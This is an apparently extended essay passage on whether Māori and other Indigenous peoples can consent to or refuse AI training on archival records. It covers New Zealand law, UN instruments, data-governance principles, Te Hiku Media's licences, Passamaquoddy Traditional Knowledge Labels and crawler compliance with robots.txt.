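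According to a summary of the chapter on the blog Ahi-ka-roa (2011), the Tribunal treated the protection of Māori knowledge as a shared responsibility, in which the Crown must protect it under te Tiriti and Māori must lead as its kaitiaki (guardians). The Tribunal found that cultural agencies, including Archives New Zealand, the National Library and Te Papa, coordinated their work poorly and needed to engage much better with Māori. It suggested that bodies such as the Māori librarians' association, the Māori artists' association and iwi organisations form an electoral college, whose representatives would "sit at a partnership table with the Crown" and help set the agencies' objectives.

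The 2018 principles claim more control for Māori than the Tribunal proposed. Under its proposal, representatives could write a policy on training requests, but individual hapū would have no veto over records about them. The Tribunal also warned that rules giving kaitiaki control over tribal material in Archives New Zealand might distance other Māori from their own knowledge. It preferred to balance control and access case by case.

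Ten years later the Tribunal considered digital trade in Wai 2522, an inquiry into the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). This trade agreement limits governments' power to restrict flows of data across borders or to make companies store data locally. According to Kukutai and colleagues, the Tribunal didn't specify which kinds of data are taonga. But it recognised that mātauranga Māori included Māori interests in the digital domain, and that this placed "a heightened duty" on the Crown to protect them. It found that the Crown fell short by relying on the agreement's exceptions.

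The CPTPP's rules on data don't apply to information that a government holds, or that someone else holds for it, so they wouldn't prevent Archives New Zealand from requiring a company to train its models on a server in Wellington. They could restrict Parliament if it later tried to make private companies keep their own copies of Māori data in New Zealand.

### What binds an archive

The Waitangi Tribunal mostly makes recommendations, which governments can ignore. No Act requires a developer or an archive to get Māori consent before training AI models on Māori data, and most of the documents that call for consent are voluntary.

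| Document | Force | Bearing on a request to train on Māori records |
|---|---|---|
| Te Tiriti o Waitangi | Courts apply it mainly through Acts and official powers | Officials may have to take it into account |
| Public Records Act 2005 | Binding | The agency head decides on access; the Chief Archivist must have processes for consulting Māori |
| Public Service Act 2020 | Binding but general | The public service must support the Crown's relationships with Māori |
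| Waitangi Tribunal reports | Mostly recommendations | The Crown should protect Māori knowledge in partnership with Māori |
| The 2018 principles, the 2023 Model and the 2025 framework | Voluntary | Māori should consent, or at least know |
| Official guidance on Māori data | Advice | Companies should get permission; agencies should consider the original purpose |

Te Tiriti can still have legal effects. In 2021 the Ministry of Health declined to give the Whānau Ora Commissioning Agency, a Māori organisation that funds health and social services, the details of all the unvaccinated Māori the agency wanted to reach. In *Te Pou Matakana v Attorney-General*, the High Court twice ordered the ministry to reconsider because it had not properly taken te Tiriti into account when using its discretion under the health privacy code.

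By analogy, a court might require the Chief Archivist to weigh te Tiriti before authorising a company to copy minute books in bulk. The government could reply that the Public Records Act already lists the measures it contains to respect te Tiriti, such as consultation, and that the courts should not add to them. Even if the challenge succeeded, the Chief Archivist would only have to decide again with te Tiriti in mind. The 2021 case is also an awkward precedent for consent, because the court's rulings favoured sharing personal information without the individuals' consent.

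The clearest official guidance is for businesses. *Māori Data and AI*, on data.govt.nz, advises them to "Avoid using Māori data for AI training without explicit permissions". It also notes that many Māori see data as belonging to their whānau, hapū and iwi, but doesn't explain which of these should give permission. Officials plan to replace the page with more detailed guidance.

The Government Chief Digital Office's *Sharing Māori data* gives agencies gentler advice. It suggests they consider whether sharing data with a supplier, including any use in training AI, fits the purpose for which they collected it. Agencies should seek free, prior and informed consent when they collect new data, and may need extra controls where the original consent was vague, much as in the 2018 brief. The page is still in development and covers suppliers of public services, not companies that want the records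 for their own products.

The Government Chief Digital Office's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI* advises staff who use public AI tools to consider not using a tool if they are unsure what it will do with Māori data. A company that followed the government's advice strictly would therefore ask for permission more often than the agency supplying the records.

Ministers have shown little sign of turning this advice into law. The government's 2025 AI strategy relies on existing law, and in 2026 Cabinet put off decisions on generative AI and Māori cultural intellectual property. In March, Waatea News (2026) reported that Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data and AI, had warned that rapid adoption of AI is risky unless national policy includes Indigenous perspectives. It also reported fears that commercial or government systems could absorb Māori data without proper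 consent.

West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, found that institutions treat commitments to Māori data sovereignty as optional, and pointed to the lack of enforceable ways to uphold collective rights. In an audit West describes, the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app met seven of 24 criteria drawn from the Model, partly met eight and failed nine. Yet the Model cites the app as a good example because it kept people's contact records on their own phones.

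The government could make some of this binding without a new Act. Under the Public Service Act, an official who leads a subject across government can, with a minister's approval, set standards that other agencies must follow. In 2023, four such standards were in place, covering dates of birth, names, street addresses, and gender and sex. A fifth could require agencies to get Māori agreement before releasing Māori data for training. Kukutai and colleagues also suggest a privacy code for Māori information, and eventually a separate Act. They report that participants at the 2020 meetings had "no appetite for yet more advisory committees".

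An institution can also bind itself through its own policy, though its board can later change that policy. Te Papa's *AI Governance Policy* (2025) treats Māori data governance as already implicit in the museum's founding idea of Mana Taonga, which recognises the continuing connection between treasures and the people they come from.

### How much counts as Māori data

Critics can reasonably object that the definition of Māori data covers almost everything. Information about Māori "environments" could include rainfall records and survey plans. Jack Hunn's 1960 report on Māori affairs would also count, though a Pākehā official wrote it. If all such records needed collective consent for any use, a historian would need permission to criticise the report and, on a literal reading, a journalist would need permission to write about a Māori politician.

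Kukutai and colleagues reject several ways of narrowing the definition of Māori data. They say agencies should not rank data as more or less Māori, or apply the rules only when a certain percentage of a dataset is Māori. They also say that removing names or iwi affiliations doesn't stop data from being Māori data. The Model doesn't prevent non-Māori from using the data, but it makes the conditions explicit. They want the data classified by its sensitivity, its importance to particular groups, and the protection it needs, which would presumably make most rainfall records noa.

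That reply works for governance, because an agency can register a very wide class of records without restricting many of them. It works less well for the 2018 brief, whose consent clause covers "all data from or about Māori" and makes no exception for what is noa. Requiring consent for every record under such a wide definition would be unworkable. The definition is more reasonable if it is used to identify the records an archive must examine, and consent to training is required only for those that Māori then classify as sensitive.

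Of 214 public bodies that Archives New Zealand surveyed, 39 per cent had identified which of their information was important to Māori. The foreign ministry, MFAT, has its own detailed definition of Māori data in its *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024). ARANZ, the professional association for archivists and records managers, has advertised a workshop on Māori data, warning that most organisations lack a working definition and that no local council has a Māori data governance framework. ARANZ was selling training, but the survey result is consistent with its warning. The workshop would add rāhui, a temporary ban, to the categories of tapu and noa. An archive could use a rāhui to withhold a series of records from bulk release until someone had looked at them.

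### Who can agree for a shared record

The minute books show why "Māori consent" is too vague an instruction. Several hapū often claimed the same block of land, and each gave evidence against the others. One page might name ancestors of a dozen whānau who now belong to three iwi. Te Tiriti guarantees authority to chiefs, hapū and all the people, so it doesn't settle which group's consent is needed.

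Kukutai and colleagues advise agencies to set a clear process for identifying the rights-holders and suggest that a new Māori data body could write the rules. For newly collected data, they require the support of "at least one" Māori collective. If that test applied to an old minute book, the company could choose whichever of the three iwi was most willing to agree. If every group had to agree, one refusal would block a project the others wanted.

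In 2015 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had breached te Tiriti by recognising a body to negotiate for all of Ngāpuhi, a northern iwi, without making sure that its hapū supported that body. Dealing with the largest iwi organisation would be convenient for the Crown, but it could repeat that mistake. Archivists are even less well placed than the Crown to judge whether an organisation has the support of hapū.

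An archive could instead let each group withhold its own evidence. This would probably do little harm to a handwriting model, which only needs examples of the script. For a chatbot that answers questions about tribal history, it could be worse than using everything, since the model would learn only the version given by the hapū that agreed. In that case it seems fairer to leave out the whole block until the groups settle the matter among themselves. The company would have to wait, but descendants and historians could still read the books.

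Heirs don't lose their copyright when they quarrel over it, so disputes over a shared tribal record need not rule out collective consent, although some people argue that they make it impractical. But heirs have courts and inheritance rules to settle their disputes. Māori would have to design an equivalent for tribal records, with a place for people who don't know their hapū, and the government would probably have to pay for it.

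### Māori who want more openness

Māori also disagree about how much to share, and the Government Chief Digital Office notes their diverse views on government use of generative AI. Rāhui Papa, who chairs Te Kāhui Raraunga, thinks AI could benefit iwi if people use it ethically. Waatea News mentions gains for language revival, environmental monitoring and iwi-run services. Someone who wants a phone to understand te reo Māori (the Māori language) may see a refusal to supply recordings as another way to leave the language behind. Amber Craig, however, objects to giving living taonga to technology companies.

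The principles leave the choice between these positions to Māori. A hapū that decided to publish all its records would be exercising data sovereignty as fully as one that closed them. Mikaere told RNZ that "it's really not about restriction, but it's about distinction". Disagreements within a group are harder, as when one branch of a family posts its whakapapa on a genealogy website and another thinks it should never have left the marae.

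Much of the demand for control is also a demand for easier access. Kukutai and colleagues complain that Māori have to pay for many birth, death and marriage certificates that contain their own whakapapa, and that some Land Court records exist only on paper in local offices. A family tracing its land may have to travel to one of these offices and photograph the pages, while a company can download a century of digitised newspapers without telling anyone.

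## Consent claimed by other Indigenous peoples and communities

Te Tiriti applies only in New Zealand, but the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which Māori advocates also cite, covers Indigenous peoples everywhere. The General Assembly adopted it by 144 votes to four. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all later endorsed it.

### What the Declaration asks of states

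The phrase "free, prior and informed consent" appears in six of the Declaration's 46 articles. Article 19, the most general, requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting a law or administrative measure that may affect them. Since a people gives consent through its own institutions, an archive can't rely on the agreement of one willing elder or of an advisory panel whose members the archive chose.

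An archive that contracts to supply a company with scans of a mission school's registers is arguably taking an administrative measure under Article 19. That article applies to states, so it doesn't cover a company that crawls the archive's website. Article 31 is more useful in that case. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to control and protect their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and requires states to take effective measures to protect that right. It doesn't mention consent, but it is hard to see how a people can control its oral traditions if anyone may copy them without asking.

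Under Article 11, states must provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without a people's consent "or in violation of their laws, traditions and customs". A people may therefore still have a claim over a song that someone handed over willingly, if their own law didn't allow that person to give it away.

Whether any of this amounts to a veto depends on the article. Article 10 forbids relocating a people without their consent. Article 19 requires only that the state try to get consent, so a government that consulted in good faith but did not get consent might still go ahead. James Anaya, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that Article 19 makes consent the aim of consultation and does not create a general veto. But he also thought that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or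 land creates a strong presumption against proceeding without consent. Critics of this position reply that a people who cannot refuse are not being asked for consent.

People usually fear a veto because one group could block a dam or a law that many others need. Refusing a training request does much less harm, since the record stays open to readers and the developer has plenty of other text. A government that builds a road despite a people's refusal can close it later, but nobody can reliably remove a record from a trained model. The presumption against proceeding without consent should therefore be stronger for AI training than for many of the projects in the veto debate. It would be weaker where other people need the model, for instance to search school registers for missing children. Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples allows limits that are set by law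 and necessary to protect the rights of others.

### The UN study on data

The Declaration doesn't mention data. The fullest UN account of how it applies to data is *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council. The study defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge in any format that is about, from or may affect Indigenous peoples. The words "may affect" make this definition even wider than that of Māori data. A timber survey that mentions nobody could count if a logging company might use it to plan work on an Indigenous people's land.

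The Mechanism distinguished between data explicitly about Indigenous peoples, data that include them once the figures are broken down, and data that may affect them indirectly. It accepted that the same rights can't apply uniformly to all three types, but it did not specify which rights apply to each. An archivist would therefore still have to decide whether a survey plan requires consent or only notice.

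Most of the study's material on consent concerns collecting new data. Its examples include the consent processes that Colombia and Brazil ran for their censuses. Reuse appears mainly in its definitions, where Indigenous data sovereignty covers the reuse of data. Indigenous data governance, as defined there, covers individual and collective consent, the return of data to the people it came from, and use by generative AI. The Mechanism did not rank individual against collective consent, whereas the Māori principles of 2018 let collective rights prevail in some contexts.

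The Expert Mechanism went further than most governments on AI, holding that Indigenous sovereignty must extend to algorithmic models and AI systems as well as to the data behind them. This is workable for a speech recogniser trained only on one people's recordings, since that people could decide who runs it. But applying this to a general-purpose model would give thousands of peoples authority over the same weights, and the Expert Mechanism's study includes no procedure for that.

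The study also cites a submission from the Indian group IT for Change, according to which India's programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities because it didn't allow for collective ownership. This harm didn't depend on AI training, so an archive that asks only about AI training could miss harm of this kind.

The Mechanism annexed its recommendations as Advice No. 18. It recommends that states and companies recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over data about them, and that states protect it through specific laws. Both should ensure that AI work adheres to free, prior and informed consent. States should support Indigenous-led repositories and archives that preserve "a memory free from the biases" of the records kept by former colonial powers. For enforcement, however, the Mechanism recommends holding AI producers and users accountable for violating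 intellectual property rights. These rights no longer cover most nineteenth-century records, and would do so only if a state first created the kind of right that Article 31 describes.

### The 2026 panel on AI

In July 2026 the Mechanism held a panel in Geneva on Indigenous peoples and AI. The United Nations published a machine-generated transcript in which some names are garbled but the main positions are clear.

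Maren Storslett, of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, wanted Indigenous peoples to have "real influence" over how others collect, govern and use data about their languages, cultures and societies. Storslett asked for consent throughout the life of an AI system, a place for Sámi in Norway's national AI programme, and money for institutions such as the AI laboratory at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences. Storslett also wanted Norwegian language models to reflect Sámi life, which requires Sámi text. This is in slight tension with wanting Sámi to decide which of that text is used.

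Australia's representative supported Indigenous data sovereignty and consent as principles, and said the country aimed to let First Nations communities keep "appropriate control" over their data. The representative listed a new AI safety institute and a planned duty of care for online services, but no law requiring consent to training. The *EU Statement* (2026) called for Indigenous peoples to take part meaningfully in AI governance "while respecting the principle" of consent, and ended by asking how states could best make them genuine partners. One answer, which the EU did not propose, would be to let a people reserve its heritage from text and data mining, as copyright owners in the EU already can.

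The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026), made the most specific demands. It objected that governments, academics and businesses were already compiling datasets of Indigenous languages and knowledge without consent. It wanted companies to stop commercial use without collective consent, and the Mechanism to provide guidance on AI. It also rejected the idea that consent could mean "simply clicking a box". The same objection applies to well-meant projects, such as a university app that asks each speaker to tick a box before recording a story that others share.

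New Zealand's delegate spoke about the growth of the Māori economy but did not mention data or consent. A speaker from the University of Auckland recommended the Māori data governance model, and the Mechanism's chair, Valmaine Toki, supported it as a key example.

The panel has had little effect at the Human Rights Council so far. Its conclusions were to go into the Mechanism's annual report, which the Council scheduled for discussion on 23 September 2026. The Mechanism's full study that year was about conflict, so AI did not get a full study as data had in 2025. Even after the data study, a draft resolution of the Human Rights Council (2025) only encouraged states to consider implementing the Mechanism's advice. The Council's autumn 2026 session also produced a new resolution on AI and human rights. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), campaign groups welcomed the resolution's attention to economic,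 social and cultural rights but wanted stronger language on how AI harms historically marginalised groups.

### Whether the Declaration binds anyone

Governments can endorse consent in Geneva with little consequence because the Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. The coalition that took office in New Zealand in 2023 agreed that the Declaration had no binding legal effect there. Anne Dennis of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council told the panel that Australia had endorsed the Declaration in 2009 but had never put its standards into domestic law and treated them largely as guiding principles.

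Supporters reply that the Declaration applies rights that states have already accepted in binding treaties. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects minorities' enjoyment of their own culture. In 2009 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors that treaty, decided that Peru had breached Article 27 by diverting water from an Aymara herder's pastures. It held that a state needs a people's consent, not just consultation, for a measure that substantially damages their culturally important livelihood. Applying that rule to archives would require a further argument, because training an AI model on a recording does not take the community's pastures and usually leaves the recording in place.

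Supporters also reply that states can make the Declaration binding in domestic law, and some have. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2024) studied the constitutions, laws and court decisions through which states have acted on the Declaration. The Implementation Project, which supports American tribal nations at the UN, reports that Canada passed an Act in 2021 requiring the government to bring federal law into line with the Declaration. The Supreme Court of Canada has since treated the Declaration as part of domestic law.

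So although the document is non-binding, that does not describe every country's position. Even so, Canada has no central law on Indigenous data. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, told the panel that non-profit bodies in Canada and the United States have filled the gap with standards that governments may recognise for their own work but that are not legislation. Arista added that there is little agreement on what "data sovereignty" means, and asked whether anyone still has a right to refuse.

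### Four sets of rules

Several of these standards are older than the UN study, and they put authority in different places.

First Nations in Canada began developing the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, after a dispute over who would control a national health survey. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal details, and controls how others collect and use it. Possession means physical control of the data, which the designers saw as the way to make ownership effective. Without it, a ministry could agree that a First Nation owned a file and still decide who copied it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre holds the OCAP trademark, and the principles are specific to First Nations, so Inuit and Métis have their own approaches.

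The Global Indigenous Data Alliance released the CARE principles in 2019 for any Indigenous people. The name stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles were written as a counterweight to the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. CARE asks data holders to recognise Indigenous authority wherever the data sits, so a national archive could follow it while keeping its holdings. According to the Expert Mechanism, governments and companies should follow a people's own rules where they exist, and CARE should be the baseline where they do not yet exist.

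The Saami Council, which brings together Sámi organisations from four countries, based its 2024 Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles on CARE. The principles are meant to let Sámi people and their institutions control data that Sámi "have been involved in producing", which is a narrower category than data about Sámi. It clearly covers an interview, but less clearly covers a tax inspector's report on a herding family or the photographs that Sweden's State Institute for Racial Biology took of Sámi from the 1920s. The people in those photographs were physically involved, but calling them producers would be grotesque. Defining the data by whom it describes would avoid this problem.

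Of the four, only the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials were written mainly for archives. Nineteen archivists, librarians, historians and others, Native and non-Native, drafted them in Arizona in 2006. They recommend that institutions find out which tribes are connected with their holdings, consult those tribes about culturally sensitive material, and consider restricting or returning it. The archive usually keeps the records and makes the final decision.

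| Rules | Who has authority | Where the records stay |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP | The First Nation | In its possession, or with a steward it accepts |
| CARE | The Indigenous people concerned | Anywhere, if the holder respects that authority |
| Sámi principles | Sámi people and their institutions | Anywhere, for data they helped to produce |
| Native American Protocols | Shared between archive and tribe | Usually the archive, with copies or originals returned in some cases |

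The Society of American Archivists considered the Protocols soon after they appeared but did not endorse them. Some members objected that an archive open to everyone couldn't apply one community's rules to its readers. The society endorsed the Protocols in 2018, called the step long overdue and apologised. The endorsement is a recommendation to the profession and doesn't oblige any institution to follow the Protocols.

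The objection about equal access is weaker against a limit on training, because such a limit leaves the files open to readers. The Protocols were written too early to plan for AI, but their method of consulting first suits a training request better than it suits a researcher with one week in the reading room.

A First Nation's possession of its records makes the biggest practical difference, much as full return would for an iwi. If a state archive holds interviews and only consults the First Nation, the outcome depends on whether the archive's current and next directors keep their word.

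### Records made before anyone asked

None of these rules can supply consent that nobody sought at the time. Suppose a folklorist working for a state museum recorded a willing Sámi singer performing a joik, a traditional chant, in 1953. By Sámi custom, a joik about a person is commonly understood to belong to that person, not to its composer or performer. The singer's consent may therefore not have been enough, and Article 11's phrase about a people's own "laws, traditions and customs" fits the case well. The museum could reasonably ask the family of the person in the joik for consent, with help from a Sámi institution, before giving the tape to a developer.

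This is easier if the museum treats each new use as a new decision. The Expert Mechanism supports that approach, insisting that the digitisation of Indigenous data must respect free, prior and informed consent, whatever happened when the record was first made. Consent can still be "prior" to the 2027 scan, though it would come 74 years after the tape was recorded. For recordings the museum put online ten years ago, it can only offer redress, such as removing the file, paying for a community archive, or refusing to supply better copies.

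Strict rules could also make a great deal of material unusable. If an archive cannot identify the singer, let alone the person in the joik, a rule of "no consent, no use" bars Sámi language projects as well as companies from using the recording. A Sámi institution could take responsibility for such recordings until a family came forward, but it would need staff and money. It would also need time, because an archive that sends it 4,000 tapes and asks for a quick answer is not really seeking consent.

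Sometimes the people whose agreement matters can no longer judge what they are agreeing to. Arista described projects that build language models in Hawaiian without the input of most Hawaiians, many of whom cannot speak the language because colonial laws kept it from their families. The knowledge is then in the model, and the community is left in what Arista called a "strange backseat position". The model would also have been trained on material that outsiders wrote, even where the text is in Hawaiian. Asking permission is not enough in that situation, because people would need time, teaching and access to the sources before they could give an informed answer.

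Refusal also has limits, because it can leave a community misrepresented. A representative of the Khmer Krom, who live in the Mekong Delta, told the panel that Vietnam classes them as an ethnic minority and denies that they are Indigenous. The representative feared that models trained on official records would repeat the denial as fact. If the Khmer Krom withheld their own testimony from developers, the official version would make up more of what a model learned about them. They have good reason to want their own accounts included, provided they can choose which ones, and a rule that covers only withholding records does not meet that need.

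### Groups that are not Indigenous peoples

The Khmer Krom case also shows that the right to be asked depends on recognition. The Declaration does not define Indigenous peoples, and the state whose archives are in question often decides whether to recognise a group. GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2025) records that the current Rapporteur, Albert Barume, devoted his first report to the Council to this problem. At the 2026 panel, an Indian member of parliament rejected the Indian government's claim that the country has no distinct Indigenous people, and an African group asked the Mechanism to press African governments for recognition.

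Other communities, such as Welsh speakers, are not Indigenous and don't claim to be. Welsh speakers have a shared language, a history of official discouragement and a large broadcast archive that would be useful for training speech models. International law protects their right to use their language as members of a minority, but it gives the group no right of collective consent. It is also unclear who would exercise such a right. Wales's elected parliament represents everyone in Wales, and most people there don't speak Welsh.

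No one owns a language, so no one can license it, but the people recorded and the broadcaster have interests. For most minority languages, it seems enough to respect those interests and give speakers a say in what the project produces. Many speakers would probably worry more about a phone that doesn't understand them than about the use of the recordings. Sign languages need more care because facial expressions carry part of the grammar, so an archive can't hide a signer's identity without damaging the record.

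Survivors of abuse in institutions have a stronger claim, since the records often describe the worst things that happened to them, and the institution at fault wrote many of those records. But survivors of a children's home did not govern themselves as a group before the home existed, and they have no customary law about who speaks for whom. Many also avoid survivors' associations, though some join. As with the Canadian claim files, a general appeal for people to state their wishes may reach very few. An association could reasonably help write the conditions for using the files, but it shouldn't be able to consent on behalf of a survivor who refuses, or have a living survivor's account closed against their wishes.

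A rule that let any group named in public records refuse their use in AI training would extend to groups that shouldn't have that power, such as former guards at a children's home, who share an experience, appear throughout the files and may have their own association. Indigenous peoples' claim to collective consent is different because they had their own laws and authority before the state that made the records existed, and the state often made those records while taking that authority away. A group that has been harmed has good reason to be consulted and protected, but harm alone doesn't give it the power to decide for all its members.

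Some states extend collective arrangements beyond Indigenous peoples. In 2007, Ecuador set up a statistical commission for Indigenous peoples, Afro-Ecuadorians and the Montubio, a rural people of the coast. Mexico told the panel that it would consult the Afro-Mexican people and 69 Indigenous peoples on a draft law that covers community media and training in AI. The 2024 WIPO treaty on patents refers to local communities as well as Indigenous peoples. Pantazi (2025) warns in *The Vital Need to Protect Indigenous Peoples’ Rights Worldwide* that merging the two categories weakens the distinct rights of Indigenous peoples. The danger is greatest when a government uses the broader term to replace a people's right to consent with a general consultation of everyone who lives nearby. Descendants of enslaved people who have their own settlements and councils can make a claim much closer to the Indigenous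 one, and an archive could recognise it without giving the same power to every group in its catalogue.

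## Licences, labels and the withdrawal of consent

An archive that accepts a community's right to refuse AI training still has to communicate that refusal to developers it may never deal with. Communities and institutions have tried contracts, catalogue labels and instructions to crawlers. These have to work before training starts, because nobody has a reliable way to remove a record from a large trained model.

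### Te Hiku Media's licence

Tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster, more than 30 years ago to help revive te reo Māori. Te Hiku now also makes language software, including Rongo, a pronunciation app, and Papa Reo, a service that processes speech for other programs. It issues this software under Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori word for guardianship.

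According to Kukutai (2024) in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, the Papa Reo licence forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori corpora (large collections of text or speech), and anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement not to do these things.

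In the licence for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, Te Hiku Media calls any attempt to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models a direct violation. Without this ban, a company that couldn't get Te Hiku's own recordings could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the software and train a rival model on the transcripts.

Who may use a recording depends on how Te Hiku Media received it. Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send recordings to Papa Reo remain their guardians and decide by their own tikanga whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. With Rongo, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of whatever speech people share and may train its models on it, but promises to do so only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the language. A learner who shares a recording through Rongo has therefore agreed in advance to training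 for a stated purpose by an organisation the learner can find, which hardly anyone whose material is in a public archive has done.

The licence relies on contract and, for software and recordings, on copyright; no special statute supports it. Te Hiku can sue a signatory who breaks the agreement. Someone who gets transcripts from that signatory isn't bound by it, though copying them might infringe copyright. A developer that collects Māori speech elsewhere on the web doesn't need Papa Reo. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) recommends, among other articles, one that describes OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, Whisper, as a case study in colonisation. The licence would not help Te Hiku against a model like that unless the developer had used Te Hiku's tools or data.

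Some of the wording would also be hard to litigate. Te Hiku grants access to people whose intentions align with tikanga, and calls the text a "living license" that will change. A Californian court would have more trouble applying the tikanga condition than a New Zealand court, which could probably do so because the country's Supreme Court accepted in the Peter Ellis case in 2022 that tikanga can form part of its common law.

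Open-source developers might object that closing the tools also keeps out Māori who would use them well. Te Hiku answers that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening everything would mainly help others. Chander and Sunder make the same complaint about the public domain. The argument is persuasive when the alternative user is a large technology company, but less so when another iwi wants to build its own dataset, because the Kaituhi clause has no obvious exception for Māori. Te Hiku gives priority to Indigenous requests, but its team is small and can't answer everyone.

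A public archive could adopt the signature requirement, if not the rest of the arrangement. Website terms are meant to bind visitors who may never read them, whereas a company that signs before receiving a copy can't claim it didn't know the terms. This would work for tapes the archive hasn't put online, but not for newspapers that anyone can already download.

### Labels on the Passamaquoddy recordings

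For material already out of copyright, communities can use Traditional Knowledge Labels, digital tags that state a community's own rules for a record. Local Contexts, a non-profit, runs the system. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, count 30 labels, including related ones for biological data. The labels cover where material came from, the protocols for sharing it, and permission to use it. Each has a fixed icon and an identifier, but the community can rewrite the description. An archive that hasn't yet found the right community can post a notice as a placeholder.

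The best-known labels are on sound recordings from March 1890, when the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes went to Calais, Maine, to try out a wax-cylinder phonograph before an expedition to the American Southwest. Over three days he recorded 36 cylinders, 31 of which remain, of songs, stories and words from members of the Passamaquoddy Tribe, mainly Peter Selmore and Newell Josephs. The Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices* describes the recordings as the oldest ethnographic field recordings known to survive.

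Harvard's Peabody Museum held the cylinders and gave them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s. The tribe learned of them only in the 1980s, according to the Maine Secretary of State, and found that a funeral ceremony had been publicly accessible for years. The Library sent cassette copies, but the cylinders were so worn that listeners could make out almost nothing. In 2015 its engineers made new transfers with better equipment. The Library gave the tribe the new files without requiring any information in exchange, and let it decide what to share and when.

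Elders listened to the recordings, identified speakers and content, and agreed to share more than 70 per cent for public education. Anderson and colleagues recount that the elders wanted Passamaquoddy names in the record and no commercial use. The new catalogue names the tribe as creator and Fewkes as recordist, whereas the old one listed Harvard as the rights holder.

The Library of Congress entry for *Passamaquoddy story of the Fisher and the Sable, part 4*, a cylinder recording of Selmore telling the story on 17 March 1890, has three labels. *Elihtasik* ("How it is done") asks users to credit the Passamaquoddy properly. *Ekehkimkewey* ("Educational") allows sharing for education. *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("This is not sold") rules out commercial use, including anything that earns a profit for people outside the tribe.

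This is much closer to consent than anything a Māori Land Court witness gave. The tribe's present members listened to the recordings 125 years after Fewkes made them, and set conditions. But the labels don't mention AI. A commercial speech model would plainly break the third label, while a university's language-teaching tool might satisfy all three. The labels are harder to apply when a university compiles a free dataset for teaching and a company then downloads it. The Passamaquoddy Tribe invites anyone unsure whether a use is commercial to email Donald Soctomah, the tribal historian, but a crawler won't do that.

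The labels also have no legal force. Copyright in the recordings has expired, and the Library of Congress states that the tribe "requests" that users follow its recommendations but leaves each user to work out what the law allows. The tribe calls itself the authority over the recordings "regardless of who is considered the 'legal owners'". Kukutai accurately describes the labels as a help to institutions and researchers who want to do the right thing, but the labels cannot compel anyone else.

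Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, published the 2026 guidance jointly with Local Contexts. Both organisations accept that public-domain status alone doesn't settle how people may use Indigenous heritage, a large concession from the open-access side. Licences and labels can still conflict, as when a recording has a licence open to everyone and a label restricting it to the community. The guidance recommends talking to the community, but a developer with a billion files and a licence that permits copying has little reason to do so.

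### Instructions to crawlers

Any website can publish a text file called robots.txt, which names crawlers and the pages they should avoid. Obeying it is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, calls the file "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

It isn't always clear whose preference a consent signal expresses. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes owners who write their own instructions from those who copy a file, switch on a setting or inherit what their web platform supplies. It cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictive rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text to three training collections, but on only 3.4 per cent of a random sample. A small community archive may have no rule simply because nobody there knows how to write one, so it would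 be a mistake to treat the absence of a rule as permission.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as a site's rules tightened from asking them to slow down to banning them from the whole site. The crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI made notable efforts to comply, but others did not. This matters to archives because they would need a complete ban for sensitive material.

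TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, has reported that AI bots increasingly ignore robots.txt. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 per cent of their requests did so in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter the figure was 30 per cent, according to Digiday. TollBit gains from publishers' alarm, and it counts any request for a forbidden page as a violation, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to follow robots.txt. Its European figure for the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent according to PPC Land (2026), doesn't show an improvement, because it covers only agents that fetch a page when a user asks a question. OpenAI's documentation warns that robots.txt may not apply to those visits.

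Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed 43 cultural institutions, of which 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic and 27 blamed bots collecting AI training data. Institutions with problems were more likely to reply, so the proportions are a poor guide to the whole sector. The interviews are more useful. Staff often discovered the bots only when a collection went offline, and some bots disguised themselves or spread their requests over many internet addresses. The bots also didn't seem to behave differently on openly licensed and restricted collections, so a notice may not keep them out.

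Institutions can block bots with a firewall instead of relying on requests to stay away. Some of Weinberg's respondents had done so successfully, though few expected the success to last. A login screen would be a stronger barrier, but respondents were reluctant to put one in front of collections meant for everyone.

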